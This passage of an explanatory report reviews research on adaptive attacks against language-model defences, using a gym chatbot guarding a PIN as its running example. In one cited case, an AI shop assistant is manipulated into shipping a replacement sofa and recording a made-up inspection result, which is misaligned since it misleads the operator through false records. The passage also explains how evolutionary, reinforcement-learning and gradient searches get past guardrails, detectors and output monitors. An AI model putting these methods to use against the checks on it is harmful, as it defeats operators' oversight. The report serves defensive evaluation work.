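Finally, the image researchers attacked a fixed target for as long as they liked, but a company can change a deployed chatbot at any time, often without telling anyone. Rando and colleagues treat this as an obstacle to science, because nobody can repeat the experiment. Such changes can also protect an operator like the gym, which can close a hole once it notices one.

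The gym should also differ from the image researchers by considering how much effort an attack takes. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds of computing instead of one, which is reasonable when the question is whether an attack exists. But a member has to send every attempt to the gym's own chatbot, where somebody may be watching, so an attack that needs 256,000 queries is much less of a threat than one that needs five.

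The image defences failed because their inventors had tested them with attacks designed for something else, or had given up on the attacks too early. The same problem arises when a tester uses conflict prompts written last spring on a system prompt written this autumn. The gym's tester should therefore design some attacks after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it, and keep them separate from any used in training.

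Two of the image researchers' practices are also worth copying. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to run each attack on a similar system without the defence. If the attack can't get the PIN out of an unprotected chatbot, its failure against the protected one is not evidence that the defence works. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each picture by the best attack against it. Suppose two attacks each extract the PINs of two out of four chatbots. Their average success rate is 50%, but if they succeeded on different chatbots, scoring each chatbot by the best attack against it gives 100%. The chatbots' owners need the second figure, because all four PINs have been extracted.

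## How feedback turns guessing into search

A door keypad with a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible codes. Someone who tries them one at a time needs 9,500 attempts for a 95% chance of getting in, because each wrong guess rules out only one code. If the keypad also showed whether the right code was higher or lower, they could start from the middle, rule out half of the remaining codes with each guess, and get in within 14 attempts.

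A combination lock is easier to open if you are told "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, even though the lock itself is the same. A chatbot doesn't give such direct feedback, but its replies vary with the wording of the request, so an attacker can build on the messages that came closer to working and drop the rest.

### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes messages, tries them on the target, scores the results, selects the most promising messages, and uses them to revise the next proposals. The loop has four main forms.

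Gradient methods worked very well on images but are much less reliable on text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to make a forbidden reply more likely. The changed numbers rarely match a real token, so the attack has to substitute a nearby one and check whether it helps. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

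In a reinforcement learning attack, the attacker is a language model trained to get better at attacking. Nasr and colleagues' attacker sends a message, reads the reply and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each task, and training then makes messages like the high-scoring ones more likely. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the early messages failed with uniformly low scores. Midway through training, a few messages partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence.

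Evolutionary search improves a pool of messages without changing the attacking model's weights. At each step, a program picks some past attempts, and a language model reads them with their results and writes eight variations. A second model scores each outcome from 1 to 10. The program keeps the best messages of several lengths and kinds so copies of one idea don't fill the pool.

People follow the same loop less formally. They can also notice things nobody thought to score, such as an odd phrase in a refusal, and switch to a completely different approach.

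### What the attacker gets to see

An attacker learns the most from a copy of the model's weights, because they can use it to compute gradients and inspect the model's internal state. This gives them a precise score even for a message that fails.

Some services return the probability of each token along with the text. An attacker can then tell when a refusal has become slightly less likely, even if its wording hasn't changed. Other services display the model's reasoning, which may reveal the rule that led to the refusal.

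The text of the replies is useful even on its own, because a language model can read a hundred of them and judge which came closest to revealing the PIN.

An outsider who hides an instruction in an email may learn only whether the PIN arrived. Nasr and colleagues point out that a bare pass or fail result essentially turns the search into random guessing, because all failures look alike, so their evolutionary search used the model's replies and the scores out of 10. An attacker who gets no answer can only send a best guess or practise on another model.

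Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used information theory to estimate how much such differences matter. Let $I$ be the number of bits that one reply reveals about the attacker's target. If the target is one of $K$ equally likely strings, and the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of getting it wrong, the number of queries $N$ must satisfy

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

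For the PIN, $K$ is 10,000. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the numerator is 11.6. If each reply reveals one bit, as the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question does, the attacker needs at least 12 queries. If each reply reveals only a tenth of a bit, the minimum is 117.

Kaneko and Baldwin then attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. One of the three kinds of attack tried to extract a hidden system prompt. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. These figures are rough, since elsewhere the paper reports that both signals together reduced the number of queries by about a factor of ten.

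The adaptive attacks also closely followed the predicted pattern, needing about half as many queries when replies revealed twice as much. The comparison attack, which kept paraphrasing a prepared request without using the replies, needed far more queries and did not follow the pattern.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026. They chose twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and attacked each one with the form of the loop that seemed most likely to work.

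Three of the defences rely on wording. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO uses a program to optimise a passage against known jailbreaks, then adds that passage to the prompt. A reinforcement learning attack got past RPO in 98% of cases, and a gradient attack did so in 96%.

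Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the reported attack success rate was 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks in which tool outputs contain hidden instructions. Evolutionary search raised the rate to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, often by imitating a system message.

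Four more defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate model to detect attacks. Another two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One of them, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret word to repeat and treats the incoming text as hostile if the model fails to do so. The attack got past this check and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

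MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the assistant takes the same actions again, the instruction must have come from the document. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design and could write instructions that took effect only in the first run.

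Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on several models, again with AgentDojo. The table gives the share of attack goals reached on two of the models, first with one fixed attack template and then with a search of up to 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
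| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(The Protect AI figures leave out some goals, because the detector mistook the secret itself for an attack and blanked it out.)

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a tester who used only the template could not have chosen between the defences. The search succeeded at rates from 47% to 81%. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both blocked every fixed-template attack, but the search still reached most of its goals. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

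The search had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. When the target had a detector, the attacker received its confidence score, which an operator would have no reason to reveal. Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They say they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, so the study does not measure how much money or time an attack takes.

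The study does report the number of queries, however, and the numbers are low. Counting only successful searches, the median was 13 queries against undefended Gemini, and the highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110 (GPT-5 Mini with MELON). A gym member could type 13 messages in a few minutes and 110 in an afternoon.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the assistant plans all its steps before it reads any untrusted text. An instruction in an email can't change a plan that already exists, so most of the attacks could not have worked. These designs suit a limited range of tasks, and they would not protect the gym's PIN from a member who asks for it directly. Most of the twelve defences tested were built against jailbreaks or instructions hidden in documents, so operators' rules in a system prompt need separate adaptive tests.

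### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues organised a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, the competitor wrote text that one of an assistant's tools would return, trying to make the assistant do something other than its assigned task. Competitors did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they could watch its reasoning and actions as it worked. The scoring favoured short attacks, so many people kept refining attacks that already succeeded.

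Competitors beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. But most submissions failed. When GPT-5 Mini used Prompt Sandwiching, 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much the model reasoned.

The share of submissions that succeed depends heavily on who submits them. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. This may be because different people attacked the two versions, or because the attackers had more practice by the time they reached the second. Either explanation is more likely than the detector making the model easier to fool.

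The evolutionary search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. Up to about 500 people attempted each scenario, so this compares a crowd with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot from run to run, so several runs would probably have narrowed the gap with the crowd.

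### Learning or just more attempts

An attacker who makes 800 attempts has more chances to succeed than one who sends a single template, even without learning from the failures. The comparisons by Nasr and colleagues therefore show what feedback and repetition can do together, but not how much of the effect comes from feedback.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the two. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. In one scenario, a coding assistant has to keep a previous user's password secret. The attacker keeps its earlier messages, the replies and the results, but the defender starts each round as if it were a new conversation.

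In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the replies. Both attackers were allowed 15 attempts. The attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and the one without won none. This is fairly direct evidence that feedback matters, though the experiment was small. No wins in 36 contests is compatible with a true success rate as high as 9.6%, so repetition alone may have had some effect.

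The attacker also has to be good at using the feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of those 13 contests, and GPT-5.4 won the other two. In the full benchmark, which used three models as both attackers and defenders, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have thought all three models considerably safer.

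The full benchmark also shows how much a test of the first message can miss. The first message succeeded in 3 of 945 contests, or 0.3%. After three rounds the figure was 3.7%, after ten it was 9.0%, and after fifteen it was 11.4%. It was still rising when the contests stopped. The final rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

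The near-zero result for first messages comes partly from the benchmark's design. While writing the scenarios, Jain and colleagues revised them so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. Scenarios in which the first message succeeded would have been less useful to them, so the benchmark probably understates how often first messages work. The later rise still shows that a low score on the first message doesn't guarantee a low score on the fifteenth.

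The attacker's success also depends on whether the defender can remember the earlier attempts. In another experiment, an attacker won 31 of 54 contests against a defender that started afresh each time, and 17 of 54 against one that could see the whole exchange. Most of the difference came from one scenario, in which the assistant extracted action items from meeting notes and the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the password scenario they fell only from 13 to 11. A chatbot that remembers a conversation may therefore resist some attacks better, but it loses this advantage if the attacker can start a new one.

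Once a search has found a successful attack, the attacker needs less feedback. Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 successful contests, unchanged, against the same model, and the sequences worked again in 67% of trials.

### When the search finds nothing

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports another large gap between fixed and adaptive tests. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% across the defences, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

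The rate for fixed attacks comes from 420 cases, while the rate for adaptive attacks, which take far more resources to run, comes from a subset of 40. The researchers chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them, so some of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

The same paper proposes a defence that trains the model to check each planned action against the user's original request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, but most of the six may have been weak. Against the undefended Qwen model, they succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, slightly less than the 33.3% for the fixed attacks, even though they were tested on more vulnerable cases. The evolutionary search is a better guide, since it succeeded in 57.5% of cases against the undefended model. Against the new defence, it succeeded in 7.5%. That drop, from 23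 of 40 cases to 3, is good evidence of an improvement, although 40 cases are too few to rule out a true rate near 20%.

Sometimes a search never finds a first success to build on. *RAISED* presents a training method that cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on the model Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. The researchers also tried PISmith, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, but its reward stayed at exactly zero throughout for most combinations of model and defence. They did not count these runs as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

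An attacker can be trained by comparing its messages in each batch and making the better ones more likely, but this is impossible when they all score zero. If only one in 10,000 of its messages would work, all 800 messages in a run will probably score zero, even though the weakness is real.

A more detailed score can guide the search, but it can also mislead it. Against StruQ, the attacker had to make the model produce a particular phrase and was scored on how likely the phrase was. The attacker found that repeating a string many times raised the score, but this was little evidence about the defence, because language models tend to continue any repetition. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded by exploiting the scoring.

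Besides checking that a failed attack works on the undefended model, testers can check whether its score improved during the search and whether several separate runs ended the same way. Having a person try also helps. Of the 29 scenarios used in both the evolutionary search and the competition, the search failed on nine, and people broke all nine.

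## Fixed and adaptive scores compared on system-prompt rules

The IH-Challenge paper of March 2026 provides the closest evidence on whether a member could talk the gym's chatbot out of a rule in its system prompt. Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow such rules and scored it on fixed test sets. They then paid people to attack it and refine their attacks as they went.

### Tasks that a program can grade

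Each task in IH-Challenge consists of a higher-priority message that states a rule, a short Python program that checks replies against the rule, and an empty slot for an attacker's lower-priority message. One system message, much like the gym's, gives the model a four-digit PIN to keep secret. Others ban certain words or require a particular word in every answer.

Guo and colleagues had a language model write the tasks, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. They kept the tasks whose grading programs sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. They left out jailbreaks because a program can't reliably decide whether a reply is harmful.

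They also give examples of errors a language model can make when grading. In one, a system message told an assistant to label texts "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and a lower-priority message asked for a capital letter. The assistant correctly answered "positive", but the judge model recorded a win for the attacker. Such errors matter more in an adaptive test, because an attacker that learns from every recorded win may end up searching for the judge's mistakes.

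The tasks also had to be easy apart from the conflict between instructions. If a rule involved counting, an attacker could give the model thousands of words to count, and the test would measure how well it counts instead of which instruction it follows.

Guo and colleagues then trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning. For each task, an attacking model without safety guardrails wrote a message for the empty slot, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, checked whether the reply passed, and revised the message until it ran out of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answered the final message several times, and training raised the probability of the replies that kept the rule. The attacking model's weights never changed, but its messages got harder because it tested them on a model that kept improving. The method closely resembles the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used for images.

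A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the training set includes harmless requests that look forbidden. A model trained without them had a slightly higher average robustness score (95.7% instead of 94.1%) but was much less helpful on a separate set of safety-related conversations (61.3% instead of 77.3%).

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) points out that the IH-Challenge training set has no conflicts between two whole tasks. For example, a system message might tell the model to summarise whatever the user sends, and the user message might then ask for a poem.

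### Scores on the fixed sets

The trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, averaged 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1% before training. That average includes tests with human attackers, so it isn't purely a fixed-set score. The paper also lists results for twelve fixed sets of conflicts from outside IH-Challenge, where the average rose from 88.9% to 94.8%.

The gains were uneven. On one of OpenAI's own test sets, adherence rose from 84% to 95% when a user contradicted the system message, but stayed at 86% when the developer message contradicted it. The score reached 1.00 on the fixed test of hidden instructions in tool output. The training also lowered the model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

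An operator who saw only the twelve fixed sets would expect the trained model to break a rule in about 5% of conflicts.

### People who could revise their attacks

For the adaptive test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers across the United States, whose education ranged from high school diplomas to doctorates. The workers attacked the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with an output monitor on 19 types of IH-Challenge task. The monitor, a second copy of the model, read the conversation and the reply. If the monitor judged that the reply broke the rule, the attack counted as a failure. Workers earned a bonus for successful attacks, under a scheme that discouraged them from sharing methods.

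| Target | Tasks assigned | Mean attempts per task | Success per assigned task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model failed about 5% of the fixed tests, but people got it to break its rule in 11.7% of their tasks. Before training, the figures were about 11% and 36.2%. Both models therefore looked considerably safer on the fixed tests than they were against people who could keep trying.

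The benefit of training, however, was no smaller against human attackers. Training cut failures on the twelve fixed sets by about half and successes by human attackers by about two-thirds, even though people made more attempts against the trained model. The comparison somewhat favors training, because the workers attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on, while most of the fixed sets were less similar. Training might give less protection to a rule unlike any of the 19 types.

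Only 1.5% of the workers' attempts against the original model worked, while it failed about 11% of the fixed tests. A typical message from a worker was therefore probably weaker than a typical prompt on a fixed list, which may be there because it once fooled a model. The workers did better overall because they could read the replies and send dozens of messages. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

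The evidence for the monitor is weaker than the evidence for the training. The percentages correspond to 31 successful tasks without the monitor and 19 with it. If the monitor had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. People also made fewer attempts per task against the monitored model, which may explain some of the drop.

### An attacker trained against a frozen model

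Guo and colleagues also reversed the training, freezing GPT-5-Mini-R and training an attacker against it. The attacker began as a version of GPT-5 without its safety guardrails and earned a reward each time the Python program found a broken rule. Its success rate started low and rose gradually during training. GPT-5-Mini-R had learned to resist an attacker that never improved, and it did worse against one that could adapt to its weaknesses.

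Adding the output monitor lowered the attacker's success rate on all three groups of tasks in this experiment and greatly slowed its progress. Results on the fixed sets had given little sign that a monitor would help. When Guo and colleagues tested several added safeguards on those sets, including the monitor, the trained model's small gains in robustness came with larger losses in general ability, and some safeguards reduced both.

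An operator who relied on the fixed-test results would probably have left the monitor out. The results probably differ because the trained model breaks few rules on a fixed test set, so the monitor has little to catch. An attacker that keeps searching will eventually get the model to break a rule, but must then also get the reply past the monitor.

### Monitors in long conversations

In June 2026, Kariyappa and Suh, at the chip company NVIDIA, tested monitors on several models after studying why the models broke rules. The models write out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could look for the step that went wrong. Sometimes the reasoning left out an instruction, and sometimes it included both instructions but gave the wrong one priority. In other cases the reasoning reached the right decision, but the reply didn't follow it. One model's reasoning included the rule against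 revealing a secret code, but its reply gave the code in a summary of its instructions.

Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to answer only in English, and later had a user ask for French. Gemma kept the rule 61.7% of the time when there was one harmless exchange in between, but never when there were eight. Yet when they asked Gemma directly whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier rule, it almost always answered correctly.

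They built two monitors around that direct question. The input monitor checks the conversation for a conflict while the model writes its answer. If it finds one, the system discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the completed draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a rule. This can catch a bad reply that followed good reasoning, but it is slower. On harmless requests to Gemma, the output monitor added 48% to the median response time, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

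The fixed test was a longer version of IHEval, the test set by Zhang and colleagues. On its rule-following tasks, the output monitor cut GPT-5.3's failures by 86%. The adaptive test used longer versions of 160 IH-Challenge tasks, ten from each of 16 categories. The attacker, another copy of Gemma, had up to eight rounds per task and received the model's reply and the result after each one. On this test, the input monitor cut the share of tasks with a successful attack on GPT-5.3 by 45%, and the output monitor cut it by 30%.

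The difference between 86% and 45% does not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the two figures come from different monitors and from test sets with different rules. For the output monitor alone, the cut was 86% on the fixed test and 30% on the adaptive one, though the test sets still differ. The adaptive attacker also had only eight rounds, compared with the 52 attempts that OpenAI's workers made on an average task, so an attacker with more rounds might have succeeded more often.

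A simpler defence also did worse in the adaptive test. Kariyappa and Suh followed the user's message with a standard reminder to obey the instruction hierarchy. The reminder sharply cut failures on the fixed rule-following tasks. Against the adaptive attacker, it helped Gemma, barely changed GPT-5.3's results and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable.

The monitors failed in different ways. In most of the attacks that got past the output monitor, it had classified the draft as compliant. The input monitor had detected the conflict in nearly all the attacks that succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the warning.

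This suggests that an operator with a secret to protect should block the reply when the input monitor finds a conflict, rather than warn the model and let it try again. Blocking would turn each false alarm into a refusal. On harmless rule-following requests, the input monitor gave unnecessary warnings 2.4% of the time with GPT-5.3 and 12.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Blocking would also lead attackers to target the monitor itself.

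### Customers who argue with the assistant

A PIN or a banned word is easy to check, but many operators' rules concern what an assistant may do for a customer. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested an airline's rules on GPT-4o. They compared attackers that wanted the same forbidden outcomes:

- A well-known jailbreak, written with no airline in mind, succeeded in 35.0% of runs.
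- A simulated customer who asked for the forbidden thing without any special strategy succeeded in 42.5%.
- An attacker that read the airline's rules and planned a deception around them succeeded in 70.0%.

The test had only 20 airline scenarios, with four runs each, and used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. But the stock jailbreak succeeded less often than a plain request. If the airline had tested its assistant only on a list of famous jailbreaks, it would have underestimated how often even ordinary customers could get the assistant to break its rules.

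*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker with less information. A language model played a customer of a shop. It could not see the shop's rules, and it changed its argument when the assistant resisted. Across 17 scenarios, the failure rate ranged from 28.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48.4% for Mistral Large 3.

These figures overstate how often the assistants broke a rule, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted a failure when an assistant refused the forbidden request but didn't complete a permitted alternative. The assistants took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 17.3% of conversations on average, ranging from 6.0% for Opus to 24.8% for Mistral.

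In one of the conversations, the assistant explained that a technician had to inspect a damaged sofa before the shop could send a replacement. The customer used that explanation and answered as if the inspection had already happened. The assistant then shipped a new sofa and recorded a made-up inspection result. Someone writing a fixed prompt would have had to guess which steps the assistant would describe.

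Hashemi Rad and colleagues did not test fixed prompts, and all four rival attacks they tested were also conversations. Their results therefore show how much a better adaptive attacker raises the failure rate. A customer with the same goal but no prescribed tactics produced failures in 20.5% of conversations, compared with 39.3% for the full attack.

In another version, the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request, and the average failure rate rose to 56.3%. Repeating all the rules before the attack made no overall difference for the two models tested, so the assistants did not seem to have simply forgotten the rules. A test set of single messages can't detect this weakness.

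Checking actions as well as words helped. A program that compared each proposed action with the shop's rules and records reduced the share of conversations with forbidden or unauthorised actions from 17.3% to 8.4%. A language model that also read the conversation reduced the share to 6.6%, but in 8.1% of harmless conversations it blocked a permitted action and never later allowed it.

Other tests from 2026 provide weaker evidence. Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, found that four models acting as bank assistants stayed safe in 49.5% to 64.5% of 107 fraud attempts. Pai and Xian ran each attempt once and had a language model grade it. An assistant could fail for not recognising the fraud, even if it gave nothing away. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, report that telling models not to reveal their system prompts lowered the quality of an adaptive program's extractions by only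 6.0%.

### From injected documents to operators' rules

Adaptive tests of operators' rules are still scarce, so it would be useful if results on instructions hidden in documents also applied to those rules. There is good reason to expect some overlap, because in both cases text with less authority conflicts with text that has more, and attackers can use the same search methods. In the IH-Challenge examples published by Guo and colleagues, the attack is in a user's message, yet training on IH-Challenge also improved resistance to instructions in tool output.

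Training against hidden instructions can also make attackers work harder, as it did in OpenAI's test with human workers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds against the trained Qwen3-4B, compared with 11 against another defence, MetaSecAlign.

The defences carry over less well to system-prompt rules. An instruction in an email usually has no authority, so an assistant can ignore it and continue the user's task, but the gym's chatbot has to do most of what members ask and refuse only a few requests. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which is the attack itself when the user is the attacker, so an operator would have to repeat the system rule instead. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the rule helped the original GPT-5-Mini on fixed test sets but slightly reduced its general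 ability.

Users also have more control over the conversation. In the attacks that *PIPETTE* (2026) considers, an outsider can change some of what the assistant reads, but not the system prompt, the user's task or the assistant's earlier actions. A gym member can't edit the system prompt either, but can choose the task, read every reply and spend several messages leading up to a request. This can get the assistant to break a rule that it would follow if each attempt were separate. In tests of jailbreaks, *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that system-prompt instructions gave reasonable protection against many separate messages, but not against attacks that built up over a conversation.

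Jailbreak results need a further adjustment because a model can usually pass a jailbreak test by refusing, which doesn't help with a rule that requires the chatbot to do something. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones, but that much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to automated search came from declining to engage.

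Operators can state the exact rule beforehand, which is an advantage over people defending against hidden instructions. This may partly explain why models in IH-Benchmark did better on average against users than against tool output. But the two Claude models with perfect scores against tool output made mistakes against users. OpenAI has a separate benchmark for direct injections, and the gym's owner would need a separate test too.

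## Repeated attempts and how success grows with them

An attacker who learns nothing from the replies can still get the gym's PIN by trying often enough. If each message has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting the PIN.

### One goal and many attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that it stays the same and that each attempt is independent of the others. As in the derivation of the rule of three, $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

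$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For small $p$, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about $0.69/p$ attempts, which is 69 attempts when $p$ is 1% and 690 when it is 0.1%. If each attempt is ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs ten times as many messages to reach the same chance. That might stop a person typing by hand, but a program could send the extra messages easily.

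The formula also shows how much testing a strong assurance would take. If the gym's owner wants no more than a 5% chance that 1,000 attempts will reveal the PIN, $p$ can be at most about 0.005%. By the rule of three, a tester would need roughly 58,000 attempts without success to be 95% confident that $p$ is that low. At these thresholds, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker might make.

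### The formula and OpenAI's human attackers

Guo and colleagues' results from workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini allow a rough check, because the paper gives both a success rate per attempt and the mean number of attempts per task. The second column of the table shows the formula's result for those two figures. The third shows the result with a different rate per attempt, the share of tasks that succeeded divided by the mean number of attempts.

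| Target | Formula with the published rate | Formula with the recalculated rate | Observed success per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 39% | 31% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 19% | 11% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 8% | 7% | 7.1% |

With the published rates, the formula overestimates success for all three targets, especially the trained model. One likely reason is that some tasks were harder than others. Suppose half the tasks had a 3% success rate per attempt and the other half were impossible. The average rate would be 1.5%, and the formula would give 39% after 33 attempts. Only 32% of the tasks would succeed, because extra attempts at the impossible half achieve nothing.

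Early stopping makes this worse. A worker who succeeds has little reason to continue, so hard tasks take up more attempts than easy ones. The pay also encouraged workers to persist with hard tasks. For most combinations of a model and a task type, 17 workers competed for a $510 pot, which the successful ones shared, so each of them earned more when fewer succeeded.

The success rate also depends on how the researchers averaged it. Suppose one worker succeeds on the second attempt and stops, and another makes 98 attempts and fails. Together they succeeded once in 100 attempts, a rate of 1%, but the average of their individual rates, 50% and 0%, is 25%.

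Guo and colleagues don't say how they calculated their success rates. If each task had at most one success, dividing successes by attempts would give about 1.1%, 0.22% and 0.16% for the three targets. The published rates are 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, and rounding can't explain the first two differences. Some workers may have continued a task after succeeding, or the researchers may have averaged the success rates of individual tasks.

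The recalculated rates fit better, but they come from the observed success per task, so the agreement is nearly automatic. A proper check would require data on which attempt was each worker's first success.

Learning between attempts makes success grow faster than the formula predicts, which is the opposite of the effect of unequal difficulty. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, the success rate was 0.3% on the first message. The formula would predict less than 5% after 15 rounds, but the attackers reached 11.4%.

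### When some goals are harder than others

Most research on longer runs of attempts concerns jailbreaks. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used a simple attack that randomly changes the surface of a request, such as its capitalization, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. The attack does not use the replies to choose its next change, so it is not adaptive, but it does not use a fixed list of prompts either.

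"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested an attack that sends many variations of the same request, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 variations per request, the attack got harmful answers to 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 it got them to 78%. On GPT-4o, 500 variations per request succeeded on 56% of the requests, 22 times the rate from sending each request unchanged 500 times.

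Both models are now old, but the shape of the curve has attracted more attention than the percentages. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. Once most goals have fallen, the left-hand side is close to the share of goals that the attacker has not yet reached. The formula is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks this share by the same factor.

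This was puzzling because the probability that every attempt at a single request fails should fall much faster. Each extra attempt multiplies it by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that one attempt succeeds, so it should decay exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the individual requests in the same data and found that their failure probabilities did decay exponentially, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

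A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the goals differ in difficulty, with values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unreached after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

so 10% of the goals remain after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every goal had a $p$ of 0.5, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts. In the mixed group, the easy goals fall almost at once, and the attacker spends the later attempts on goals that are hard to reach.

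The Beta distribution covers a wider range of cases. It describes a quantity between 0 and 1 by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the even spread is the case in which both equal 1. If $p$ follows a Beta distribution, the share of goals still unreached is

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

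for large $k$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The first fraction doesn't depend on $k$, so the share falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ means that many goals have a $p$ very close to zero, and the attacker's progress is slow.

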